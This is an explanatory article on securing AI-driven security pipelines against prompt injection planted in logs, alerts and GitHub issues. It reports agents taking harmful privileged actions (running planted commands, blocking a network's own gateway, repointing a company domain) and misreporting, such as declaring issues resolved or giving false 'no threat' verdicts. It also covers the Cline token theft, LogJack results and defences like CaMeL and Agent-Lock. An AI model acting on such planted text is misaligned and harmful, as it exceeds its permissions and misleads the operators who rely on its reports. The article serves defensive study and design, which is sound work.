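In the defence system described in *PocketAgents* (2026), agents write reports that name the machines or addresses to act against, and software rejects any report whose target doesn't appear in the data the agent received during that session. This stops the agent from acting on a target it made up, but an attacker who can put the target's name into the data can still get past the filter, for example by mentioning a healthy server in a forged log line. The filter could instead require the name to appear in a field that outsiders can't write, such as the source address the server records.

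Another approach compares different kinds of evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests converting metrics, traces and logs into comparable features $\phi_m$, $\phi_t$ and $\phi_\ell$, and accepting them only if

$$d(\phi_m, \phi_t, \phi_\ell) \leq \delta,$$

where $d$ measures how much they disagree and $\delta$ is a limit set beforehand on clean data. A forged log line that reports a crash would fail this check if the metrics showed the server running normally. The survey offers this as a proposal and warns that correlated sources can agree and still be wrong.

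AIOpsDoom would probably pass a check that compares error counts in the logs and metrics, because the attacker causes hundreds of real errors that appear in both. Only the explanation for the errors is false, and the check can't detect that.

Conventional tools can be a more useful check for some attacks. If a pattern-matching rule finds a database command in a web address and the model's summary describes the traffic as routine, the software can escalate the case. This check would have caught a summary in Pandey and Bhujang's study that described an unmistakable SQL injection as routine. A second language model could look for subtler contradictions, but it would have to read the same planted text and might be misled too.

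Karanjai and colleagues tested a layered defence that combined input filtering, stricter instructions to the model and output validation. It reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, and 8.4% of attacks still worked. That reduction would lower the average success rate from 83.4% to 8.0% and the highest from 88.2% to 8.5%, so the 8.4% fits the highest rate better.

The layers clearly help, but one attack in twelve is still a lot when an intruder can send hundreds of requests. LogInject is a fixed set of attacks, and an intruder who adapts to the filters would probably succeed more often. Karanjai and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in security-critical decisions.

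## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

The owner of a security pipeline should assume that some attacks will get past the filters, and examine what the model's output can trigger. If the model only writes summaries, a successful attack produces a false summary. If the model is an agent with access to a shell, which runs any command it receives, the attacker can do whatever the agent's account can do.

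### Agents that run commands from logs

The benchmark *LogJack* measures how often agents carry out repairs that an attacker has suggested in a log. Harsh Shah, an independent researcher, wrote 42 log entries, error reports and similar records and stored them in Amazon's cloud. Ten were harmless, and the other 32 contained a command that would, for example, give an account more permissions, copy data out of the company, or download and run a program. Some were labelled as an override, while others imitated the company's own repair instructions, with an invented document number.

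Eight models then acted as debugging agents, with tools for reading records and issuing commands. Shah's software intercepted the commands, so none ran. Each model received each record five times under each set of instructions, on 9 and 10 April 2026. The table gives shares of 160 trials with planted commands, except in the last column, which covers 50 trials with harmless records. In the fourth column, the agent was instructed to report its findings and not to fix anything.

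| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued the planted command when told only to report | Dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
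| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models have replaced most of these. The last column matters because some harmless records described repairs that engineers had already finished, and a few models tried to repeat them. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on planted ones, so the attack did not cause all of them. Sonnet issued none on harmless records, so the planted text seems to have led it to issue dangerous commands, although it never copied the attacker's.

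Detecting the attack didn't reliably stop an agent from acting. Opus detected the planted text in 128 of its 160 trials and Sonnet in 115. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a command as suspicious, removed the web address that would have received stolen data, and issued the rest, which changed a setting on a production system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". He reports it only for that model and doesn't give a rate, but it shows why a pipeline shouldn't treat an agent's warning as proof that the attack has been stopped.

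Telling agents to report and do nothing else worked well for seven of the eight models. Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials, because it still had access to the command tool. Without that tool, the rate would have been zero for every model.

### Security agents that turn on their owners

An agent that responds to attacks can cause harm with just its ordinary tools. Nguyen calls an attack actuator hijacking when log content leads an autonomous security system to take a harmful privileged action, such as blocking an address or isolating a machine. As in other attacks that plant text in logs, the attacker needs no access to the security system.

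Nguyen demonstrated the attack on a deployed system in which a language model read the logs and controlled the firewall. Without defences, the system did what the attacker wanted in three of eight scenarios, and in one of them it blocked the network's own gateway. With Nguyen's full defence, no harmful action got through in any of the eight. These results show that the attack can work and that a defence can stop it, but they come from one unnamed model on one deployment, and eight scenarios are too few to estimate how often either would happen.

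The security company Tenet showed a similar attack at the DEF CON conference in August 2026. As SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes it, the attacker plants text in a request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks and records word for word. When an analyst later asks the coding agent Claude Code to review the event, the agent reads the planted text, points the company's domain at a server the attacker controls, and reports the issue as resolved. Tenet counted nine successes in ten attempts.

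Tenet sells protection against such attacks and chose its own wording for the planted text, so its rate isn't comparable with Shah's. The company traces the problem to agents that read outside data, trust it and can act on it.

### The Cline incident

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, connected a Claude agent to their GitHub repository to triage issues, which any GitHub user can submit. They gave the agent too much access: it could run shell commands, and its prompt included each issue's title. Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, describes in *Clinejection* how he tested it on a copy of the repository. In every attempt, an instruction planted in an issue title led Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced, to install a package from a source he controlled.

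The agent could read the code but not change it, and its machine existed only for the length of the job. However, that machine shared a cache of reusable files with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the legitimate files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would load the altered files and expose the tokens (digital keys) that Cline used to publish its software.

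Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and got no answer until he published it on 9 February. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of publication and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. That version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for.

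The theft is confirmed, but how it began is not. Khan found signs in the build records that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the triage agent the most obvious way in, though neither he nor Rizwan shows that the thief used it. Khan did show directly that planted text could steer a copy of the agent that differed from the original only in its logging.

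Researchers at the security company Radware and the Technion, an Israeli university, searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査* reports that they found 2,281 items in issues, code submissions and comments, and classed 43 as malicious. Most of the rest were developers' notes to their own agents. The researchers tried the 43 on five models, and four never complied. The fifth, gpt-5.6-luna, complied with eight. It is a small, fast model of the kind that teams choose for sorting large numbers of issues.

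### Privileges, credentials and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task requires. Cline's agent needed to read and reply to issues, but not to run commands. Rizwan says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Similarly, an agent that reads logs and proposes repairs does not need the ability to carry them out.

Some tasks need a dangerous tool at one step. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tests software that hides such a tool until a variable in the system's records authorises its use. Planted calls succeeded 0% of the time when the attacker couldn't write to that variable, and 100% of the time when the agent could always see every tool. In 240 trials where the attacker could forge the variable, 25% succeeded. The measure tracks whether the dangerous tool was within reach, so the 0% result follows from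 the design, however persuasive the text was.

Permissions usually belong to an account, though, and an account often covers more than one task. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a user who belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A. A planted log entry can lead the agent to read project B's files, and the system's records will show only permitted activity by that user. To prevent this, the software would have to grant access separately for each task.

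Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use any that the agent exposes. Cline's npm token still worked eight days after the company thought it had deleted it, but a one-hour token would have expired. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and publishes through a system that ties each release to a particular build. That system wouldn't stop an intruder who controls the build while it runs.

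A sandbox can contain the damage from a command that does run, if it shares nothing important with other systems. Cline's temporary machine would have been a reasonable sandbox without the shared cache. Unrestricted network access is the other common gap, because a sandboxed agent that can contact any address can still send secrets out. According to SC Media, Tenet has released a tool for coding agents that denies outbound connections by default and stops the agent's commands from reading credentials.

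Rate limits help against an attacker who needs many actions. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, February 2026) describes a policy program that hands control to a person if an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. An agent could stay within that limit and still take three a minute, or 4,320 a day, so a short window needs a daily cap as well. Addington's design also includes budgets for each machine and each identity, but none of these limits prevents a single harmful action.

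Actions that someone can undo are the safest to automate. A firewall block can expire after an hour, and a person can reconnect an isolated machine, but nobody can make a leaked password secret again. Closing a case is only partly reversible, because any intruder keeps whatever they gained before an analyst reopens it.

### Checking actions and arguments

An allowlist specifies the actions an agent may take and blocks all others. The check has to run in ordinary software outside the model. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) contrasts two ways to use labels that record where data came from. In the first, the model receives the labels and is supposed to refuse actions that untrusted data caused. In the second, separate software intercepts each consequential action and denies it if its type is unrecognised, its origin can't be established or its permission has expired.

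Checking only whether an action is permitted isn't enough, because the harm often comes from its arguments, the values passed with it. Blocking an address, for example, can be useful or disastrous depending on the address. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* therefore checks the authority behind each value separately. An agent may copy a line from a log into a comment as evidence, but the same line can't supply the value that marks a request as approved. Nguyen's defence applies this idea to security tools by requiring every argument of a privileged action to come from a field whose origin the system trusts, never from the model's free-text reasoning.

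Addington's program, Agent-Lock, combines several such rules. It ran five times on each of 50 synthetic incidents, using GPT-4, a model long since replaced. On the 15 incidents that contained planted instructions or forged evidence against internal machines, the unprotected agent took a harmful or incorrect action 22% of the time, while the protected agent never did. With the protection, the share of real threats handled correctly fell from 98% to 94%.

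The check on where evidence came from seems to have provided much of the protection. With that check off, 8 of the 10 planted instructions succeeded. Eight successes would already be more than half of the 15 incidents, which is hard to reconcile with the 22%, so the exact rates deserve little confidence.

Agent-Lock also learns how far to trust each source. It keeps a score $\tau$ between 0 and 1 for each field and updates it after every incident:

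$$\tau_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\tau_t + \eta\, y_t,$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the evidence led to a good outcome and 0 if it didn't, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose a field starts at 0.5, $\eta$ is 0.1 and actions require a score of 0.8. Nine good outcomes in a row raise the score to 0.81. An attacker could send nine real but worthless attacks that describe themselves truthfully in the user-agent string, and plant a lie in the tenth. Addington proves that learning can't weaken the absolute ban on disrupting critical machines, but that proof doesn't cover actions that depend on the score. A field that outsiders can write to should have a fixed low score, whatever its record.

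### An attempt to block the company's own server

Suppose an agent may block addresses at the firewall, and an attacker wants it to block the company's payment server, 198.51.100.20. The danger isn't hypothetical. Promptfoo summarises a test environment, OpenSec, in which planted text makes an incident-response agent isolate machines or block domains that the attacker has named. Four rules stand between this agent and the firewall:

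1. The argument must be a single address, and the block must expire within an hour.
2. The address must come from the source field that the web server recorded.
3. The address must not be on a list of protected addresses, which includes the company's own servers.
4. The agent may block at most ten addresses an hour.

The attacker sends requests from 203.0.113.7 and writes in the user-agent string that the attack really comes from 198.51.100.20. This leads the model to propose blocking that address. The proposal passes the first rule, but the second stops it because the only source address in the record is 203.0.113.7.

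The attacker then finds a way to relay an attack through the payment server itself. The source field now correctly contains 198.51.100.20, so the proposal passes the second rule, but the third rule, the protected list, stops it. The protected list is the rule that secures the server in both attempts, regardless of the model's conclusion.

Agent-Lock's sample rules would handle the second attempt less well. The rule for critical machines covers shutting down and isolating a machine but not blocking its address, so the decision to block depends only on trust in the evidence. The sample code also takes the name of the evidence source from the agent's proposal. A manipulated agent could falsely name a trustworthy source, so the program should look up the record itself instead of relying on the proposal.

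A protected list is reliable only if it is kept up to date. Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from its inventory as critical, which is a sensible default for the company's own address range. That default can't apply to outside addresses, because most attackers' addresses are missing from the inventory too. An attacker who shares an address with real customers, for example through a mobile network, can still get those customers blocked, though the one-hour expiry limits the damage.

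### Planning before reading

A few rules can cover every harmful argument for address blocks. General-purpose agents have many more tools, so researchers have looked for designs that protect all of them at once. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the two-model pattern. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers as variables, and the privileged model refers to them by name without seeing their contents.

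The pattern protects the plan but not the values the plan uses. If the plan is to find a colleague's email address in some notes and send a report there, planted text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, which protects these values too. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and an interpreter tracks where every value came from.

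Suppose an analyst tells such a system to check alert 31 and, if the request was an attack, to block its source for an hour. The privileged model sees this sentence and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program along these lines:

```
alert   = get_alert(31)
verdict = ask_reader("Is this request an attack?", alert.request)
if verdict == "yes":
    block_address(alert.source, hours=1)
```

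The interpreter runs the first line and labels each part of the alert, marking the source address as recorded by the server and the request as written by an outsider. The second line sends the request to the quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed form. The interpreter labels the answer as derived from an outsider's text. If the answer is "yes", the interpreter reaches the last line and checks the security policy before it calls the tool. The policy might require that the source address come from the server's own record and not be on the protected list. If the check fails, the system can refuse the call or ask the analyst.

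Planted text in the request can't add a step to this program, replace the address or lengthen the block. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't change the program the privileged model wrote, and that no tool receives a value the policy forbids. The guarantee holds even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model, but it assumes that the analyst's sentence is trustworthy, the labels and policies are right, and the interpreter has no bugs.

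On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of ordinary tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Both figures come from 2025 models that newer ones have replaced. The typical task needed nearly three times as many tokens, so it cost more and took longer. Some tasks don't fit the design because the right steps depend on text that the privileged model must not read. For example, a *LogJack*-style debugging agent has to read the logs to find out what needs repairing.

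Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets the agent plan as it goes. It gives every piece of data a label for how far the system trusts it and another for who may see it. Whatever the model has read determines the trust label of what it does next:

$$\ell(\text{action}) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n).$$

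The operator $\sqcup$ returns the more restrictive of two labels, so one untrusted log line among a hundred trusted records makes the action untrusted, and a policy can then forbid it. The agent can avoid losing its privileges at the first log line by storing a tool's result in a variable without reading it, or by having a separate model answer a narrow question about it. Software restricts the form of the answer, so a yes-or-no question returns one bit.

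### Protected actions and unprotected verdicts

In triage, the attacker wants to change that one bit. In the CaMeL example, planted text that turns "yes" into "no" leaves the program intact and violates no policy, but the attacker's address stays unblocked. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL isn't meant to stop planted text from, for example, making a model summarise an email falsely, as long as no data goes where it shouldn't.

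The difficulty comes from the purpose of a triage model, which is to make the pipeline's action depend on the model's judgement of text that may be hostile, and not from a flaw in the program. Let $s$ be the data the pipeline trusts and $u$ the text the attacker wrote. The model's verdict is $v = M(s, u)$, and the pipeline's action is $a = g(s, v)$. The attacker has no influence over the action only if $g(s, v)$ is the same for every verdict that $u$ could produce, but then the company has no reason to ask for a verdict.

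A tracking system can at least expose the dependence. If the interpreter treats everything inside the "if" as derived from the outsider's text, a strict policy will block those actions until a person approves them. Every alert the model judges using attacker-written text would then need approval, and the company would lose most of what it had automated.

Nakajima, in *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (2026), found the same division in practice. He attacked an agent that investigates compromised computers through Velociraptor, a forensic tool. He planted text in the name or settings of a scheduled task on the compromised machine, or in a web server's response. Some attacks made the agent run the attacker's program, while others made it report that it had found no threat or that a harmless Windows task was malicious. Restricting the agent to Velociraptor's "investigator" role, which can't run arbitrary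 programs, stopped the first kind of attack but not the false reports.

Nakajima also measured how often the planted text hid a malicious scheduled task. He worded the investigation request in four ways, from a detailed request with a fixed answer format to a casual question, and ran 50 trials of each.

| Request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
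| Detailed, fixed format | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

These models are no longer current. Nakajima credits the fixed format for the low rates in the first row, but the detailed request also set out the steps of the investigation and asked for signs of suspicious activity, which may have helped. His planted text also called for a particular sentence, which the format had no place for. An attacker who knew the format could ask for a false value inside it. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, even with fixed answers, a third of malicious entries were labelled benign when the planted text claimed authority.

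A company can limit which way a verdict may push the outcome. Suppose a conventional rule gives an alert priority $r$, the model gives it priority $m$, and the pipeline uses

$$p = \max(r, m).$$

If the rule's score $r$ is 7 and planted text makes the model's score $m$ 1, the alert keeps its 7. The attacker can then use the model only to raise false alarms. The drawback is that the model can never close an alert that the rule rates as serious. This method also can't protect against an attack that the rule misses, because $r$ is already low and planted text can keep $m$ low too.

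### What human approval adds

When software can't verify a verdict, the usual solution is to ask a person. Shah recommends letting an agent read freely, requiring approval for changes, and blocking shell commands and permission changes outright. Approval works best when the reviewer can see that the action itself is wrong. For example, an engineer can reject a request to point the company's domain at an unknown server without knowing how the agent was misled.

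However, reviewers tire, and most of what they see is harmless. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed security analysts, and the paper's title, *99% False Positives*, reflects how the analysts described their alarms. An agent that asks for approval gives reviewers even more to check. If it proposes 200 actions a day and an attacker manipulates one every two weeks, the reviewer sees 2,799 sound proposals for each manipulated one.

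People also tend to accept a machine's advice. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of this tendency, mostly in health care, and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in the experiments it pooled. Those systems had not been manipulated. A manipulated agent may also justify its mistake, as in the AIOpsDoom tests, where agents added true details that made a false diagnosis more convincing. Reviewers should therefore see the exact command and the original record separately from the agent's explanation.

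Approval also has to cover every route to the action. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval. The stolen npm token could publish a release directly, so nobody had to approve the unauthorised version.

False verdicts are even harder for reviewers to catch. Nakajima suggests that reviewers check whether the agent's answer has the right format, contains suspicious commands and stays within the expected scope. A false report of "no threat" passes all three checks. It also proposes no change to any system, so if the pipeline closes the case automatically, reviewers may never be asked to approve it.

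A team can instead have analysts reinvestigate a random sample of closed cases without showing them the model's verdict. If the team samples 10% of cases, an intruder who needs one case closed has a 90% chance of escaping the sample, while one who needs ten closed has about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$). The sample has to be random because an attacker who can influence the verdict can probably also influence the model's estimate of which cases need rechecking.

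## Combining the controls, and what the combination can guarantee

Rechecking closed cases can only find mistakes in cases the pipeline opened. When a scanner passes a malicious attachment, it raises no alert, so there is no case to recheck. The owner needs controls at every step and needs to know which of them would detect a given attack.

### The example pipeline with its controls in place

In the example pipeline, a file-type model chooses a scanner for each attachment, the scanner raises alerts, a language model ranks them, and an agent isolates the machine or closes the case. The table adds controls from the earlier sections and assumes that ordinary detection rules also monitor the company's machines and web gateway and send alerts to the same queue.

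| Step | Controls | If the model gives no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| File-type model | A private version of the model; ordinary software that checks the extension and header | Every scanner receives the file |
| Specialised scanner | Adversarial training; signatures of known malware | The mail server holds the file |
| Alert record | Escaping; tags around text from outsiders; detection rules that read the original text | No model at this step |
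| Language model | Fixed answers; no power to lower the priority that a rule has set | An analyst receives the case |
| Agent | One-hour isolation only; a list of protected machines; no power to close a case that a rule rates as serious | The case stays open and an analyst receives it |

Suppose an attacker alters a malicious PDF so that the file-type model labels it an image. If the file still has its ".pdf" extension, the label and the extension disagree, so the pipeline sends the file to both scanners. Simple rules of this kind also protected Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that Gmail blocked a file named "sample.exe" at upload, before Magika could examine it.

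The attacker can respond as the researchers did, by removing the extension and fooling the header check too. The pipeline can still run every scanner on any attachment without an extension. That takes more computing power, but probably for only a small share of attachments.

Now suppose the PDF scanner does receive the file, but the attacker has also added enough harmless content to bring the file's score just below the threshold. A monotone detector with sound features would have resisted this, but the company chose an ordinary one to avoid false alarms. The scanner passes the file without raising an alert, so the controls around the language model and the agent are never used.

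An employee opens the file, and it starts a command shell. A PDF reader almost never has a reason to start a shell, whatever the file's bytes look like, so a detection rule on the machine raises an alert with a priority of 7 out of 10.

### A planted log line

The malware has meanwhile contacted the attacker's server, and the web gateway has logged the request. The attacker, posing as the IT department, wrote in the request's user-agent string that the machine is running an approved test. The pipeline attaches this log line to the alert.

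Escaping leaves the note unchanged, and an injection detector would probably miss it too. The tags mark the field for the language model as written by an outsider. If the model relies on the note anyway and answers "benign" (priority 1), the answer passes the format check because it is one of those permitted.

The pipeline then takes the higher of the two priorities, so the alert keeps its 7 and the agent cannot close it. An analyst receives the alert, with the original log line shown separately from the model's summary. The attacker has still gained some time from the note, because an answer of "malicious" would have made the agent isolate the machine at once. The company could avoid the delay by letting the rule trigger a one-hour isolation whatever the model answers.

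If no rule had fired, or if the rule had given the alert a 2, the note would probably have decided the outcome. These controls work best when the pipeline has evidence the attacker didn't write, such as the record of the shell starting.

### When a model refuses or runs out of time

An attacker can also try to stop the language model from answering. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* describes a test of this tactic by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. Agents based on five models attacked a mock corporate network in Amazon's cloud, and in some runs a decoy password contained text designed to trigger the models' safety refusals. The agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of runs without the text and in 15% of runs with it. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have replaced, gained full administrator access in 93%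 of runs without the text and in none with it.

Tracebit meant the text as a defence, but an attacker could plant it for a triage agent to read. A triage agent might be harder to stop, because Tracebit's agents were carrying out attacks and may already have been close to refusing. A backup model from another developer would help a little. Tracebit found that text about dangerous biology stopped Western models and text in Chinese about politically sensitive topics stopped Chinese ones, but an attacker can include both.

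The pipeline can fail closed with a few lines of ordinary software:

```
r = priority set by the detection rules
answer = ask_model(record, time_limit=30)
if answer in ("benign", "suspicious", "malicious"):
    priority = max(r, priority_of(answer))
else:
    priority = r
    send_to_analyst(record)
```

Without the last line, a refusal would leave the alert at $r$, just as an answer of "benign" does, and the pipeline would close every case that the rules rated as minor. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends the same default for agents. It advises operators to make agents stop and escalate to a person when the situation is uncertain.

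But escalation gives the attacker something new to exploit. Suppose the company's analysts can review 400 cases a day and normally receive 250. An attacker sends 1,000 emails a day that each make the language model refuse, so the analysts now have 1,250 cases. If they take them in random order, a real intrusion has a 32% chance of being reviewed that day.

Grouping similar cases helps. If the 1,000 emails come from 20 senders and the pipeline makes one case for each sender, the analysts have only 270 cases. An attacker can defeat this by using 1,000 sending addresses. The company could then reserve 100 reviews a day for cases where the model gave no answer, leaving 300 for the usual 250 cases. Analysts could still review every ordinary alert during the flood, but an intruder who triggers a refusal for their own case would have a 90% chance of avoiding review that day.

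The mail server should therefore hold such an attachment until someone has reviewed it. Legitimate mail that the model couldn't process has to wait too, so the attacker can still cause delays. Delays are usually better than a missed intrusion, but a hospital or a trading firm might disagree about some kinds of message.

The agencies also warn of sponge attacks, which use up computing power, memory or calls to a model. These attacks are worse than individual refusals because they can also make other people's alerts time out. Ordinary software should limit the length and processing time of each input before the model receives it, and give each sender a separate budget.

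### How layers add up

People often justify layers with a simple calculation. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, they jointly miss $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. In general, the share that passes all three is

$$P(M_1 \cap M_2 \cap M_3) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1 \cap M_2),$$

where $M_i$ means that layer $i$ misses the attack. The last two terms are the ones that matter. An attack that passes the first layer may well be the kind that passes the others.

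Suppose the first layer misses 10% of attacks, the second misses half of the attacks that passed the first, and the third misses 80% of those that passed both. Then $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 4\%$ of attacks pass all three layers.

| Of 10,000 attacks | Independent layers | Related layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the first layer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Also pass the second | 100 | 500 |
| Also pass the third | 10 | 400 |

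Each layer could miss 10% of all attacks in both columns, so testing the layers separately would not reveal the fortyfold difference. To detect it, the owner has to run the same attacks through all the layers together. The layered defence that Karanjai and colleagues tested on LogInject still let 8.4% of attacks through.

Models with similar designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes, which is why attacks built on one copy of Magika also fooled others. The explanation Nasr and colleagues cite from earlier research is that small changes to an input push such models' scores in similar directions.

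A method called similarity unpairing is meant to remove this similarity by training the public copy of a model to stay accurate while responding to small changes differently from the private one. Attacks built on a single public copy worked less well after this training, and also when the two models had different architectures. In both cases, an attacker who trained enough additional models regained much of the lost effectiveness, so variety among models helps but doesn't make them independent.

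The joint guidance recommends a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run. That agent should see only the proposed action and the trusted fields, so that the same planted text can't mislead both agents.

A rule-based check can help more than a better model because its mistakes have different causes. Suppose the third layer is replaced with a rule that misses 30% of attacks, regardless of which ones the models missed. The combined miss rate falls from 4% to $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 1.5\%$, even though the rule by itself misses three times as many attacks as the model it replaced. An attacker who knows the rule can sometimes avoid it altogether, as the researchers did with Gmail's extension check, and the combined miss rate then rises to 5%.

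Adding layers also increases false alarms. If the pipeline flags a file whenever any of three layers does, and each has an independent false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%. The company with 99,900 harmless attachments a day would have 2,967 false alerts instead of 999. Related layers would produce fewer, since they would often flag the same harmless files.

### Logs, retests and recovery

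All these rates change when someone updates a model, rewords a prompt or adds a rule. For each verdict, the pipeline should record the original input, the text the model received after filtering, the versions of the model, prompt and rules, the answer, and any action that followed. Without the original input, nobody can tell later whether a filter removed the evidence. The agencies advise running agents where they can't write to the logs, so that a manipulated agent can't delete the record of its actions. They also acknowledge that agents' logs are large and repetitive, which makes them hard to search. Attacker text stored in the logs could still manipulate any model that reads them later.

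The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends keeping an audit log of changes to system prompts and other settings. Adding a single paragraph to a prompt considerably changed the results of Jain and colleagues' attacks, but logging such changes is easy to neglect because a prompt looks like text rather than software.

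After each change, the team should repeat its adversarial tests. The team can also run the new version beside the old one before giving the new one any control. If the two versions disagreed on 3% of 2,000 daily alerts, analysts would have 60 alerts a day on which to compare verdicts. If the team rents its model, it should ask for a fixed version, because the supplier could otherwise replace the model without the team noticing.

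To roll back a bad change, the team needs matching copies of the old model, prompt, rules and thresholds, because a threshold chosen for one scanner's scores may give a very different false-positive rate with another's. Rolling back also restores old weaknesses. After a poisoning attack, the team needs a copy from before the poisoned data arrived, and provenance records to establish when it arrived.

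If an attacker has manipulated an agent, the team should first take away its tools and credentials and leave the rule-based alerts running. It should also test that the old credentials no longer work; Cline, for example, deleted the wrong token. The team can then use the logs to find other inputs with similar text and the cases it must reopen. If the agent judged 2,000 alerts a day with a faulty prompt from Monday to Friday, that could be as many as 10,000 cases. A search for the planted wording may also miss variants.

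Responses to alerts can also be too slow. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. This is a reason to agree in advance on reversible steps that software is allowed to take immediately.

### What official guidance asks for

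*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) is the least settled of the main documents. NIST published it as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and invited comments until 30 January 2026. The draft applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. A security pipeline falls under at least two of them.

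NIST held three online working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026. It has since renamed the project, replacing "AI" with "SI" for "super intelligence". In November 2026, NIST was still reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page, so no vendor can yet claim to meet a final version.

ETSI adopted the final version of its standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners released final joint guidance on agents, but it is only advice.

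| Subject | ETSI EN 304 223 | Joint guidance on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Systems withstand unexpected inputs and system failure (required) | Agents stop and escalate when uncertain |
| Logs | Record system and user actions (required) | Record all exchanges between agents |
| Updates | Re-evaluate released models before using them (required); treat a major update as a new model (recommended) | Evaluate continuously and reduce autonomy after failures |
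| Recovery | Keep tested incident and recovery plans (required); be able to restore a known good state (recommended) | Keep versions and be able to roll back |
| Permissions | Grant only what the function needs (required) | Grant the minimum and check each action as it happens |

The two documents agree on most of this. The ETSI standard covers AI systems in general, so it applies to the file scanner as well as the agent. It requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks but acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain whatever controls people apply. Meeting the standard is better evidence that the process is sound than that the pipeline can't be fooled.

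The joint guidance is stricter about use and says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Disconnecting machines does not fit that description. In a notice of 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging and said agents could become a powerful aid to defenders. It advised starting with low-risk uses, requiring approval for high-impact actions, and ensuring people can reverse what an agent does. A company that followed both would let its agent summarise information and propose actions for some time before letting it isolate anything.

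Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reported in October that NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency had listed ten voluntary practices for handling agents that go wrong, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

### Limits that no engineering removes

Some limits are mathematical. In *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1987), Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. Suppose a perfect detector $D$ exists. Someone could then write a program $V$ that runs $D$ on itself and does the opposite of what $D$ predicts:

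$$V = \begin{cases} \text{stop without spreading} & \text{if } D(V) = \text{"virus"}, \\ \text{spread} & \text{if } D(V) = \text{"not a virus"}. \end{cases}$$

Whichever answer $D$ gives is wrong, so $D$ can't exist. Attackers do something similar in practice when they test malware against a scanner and change it until it passes.

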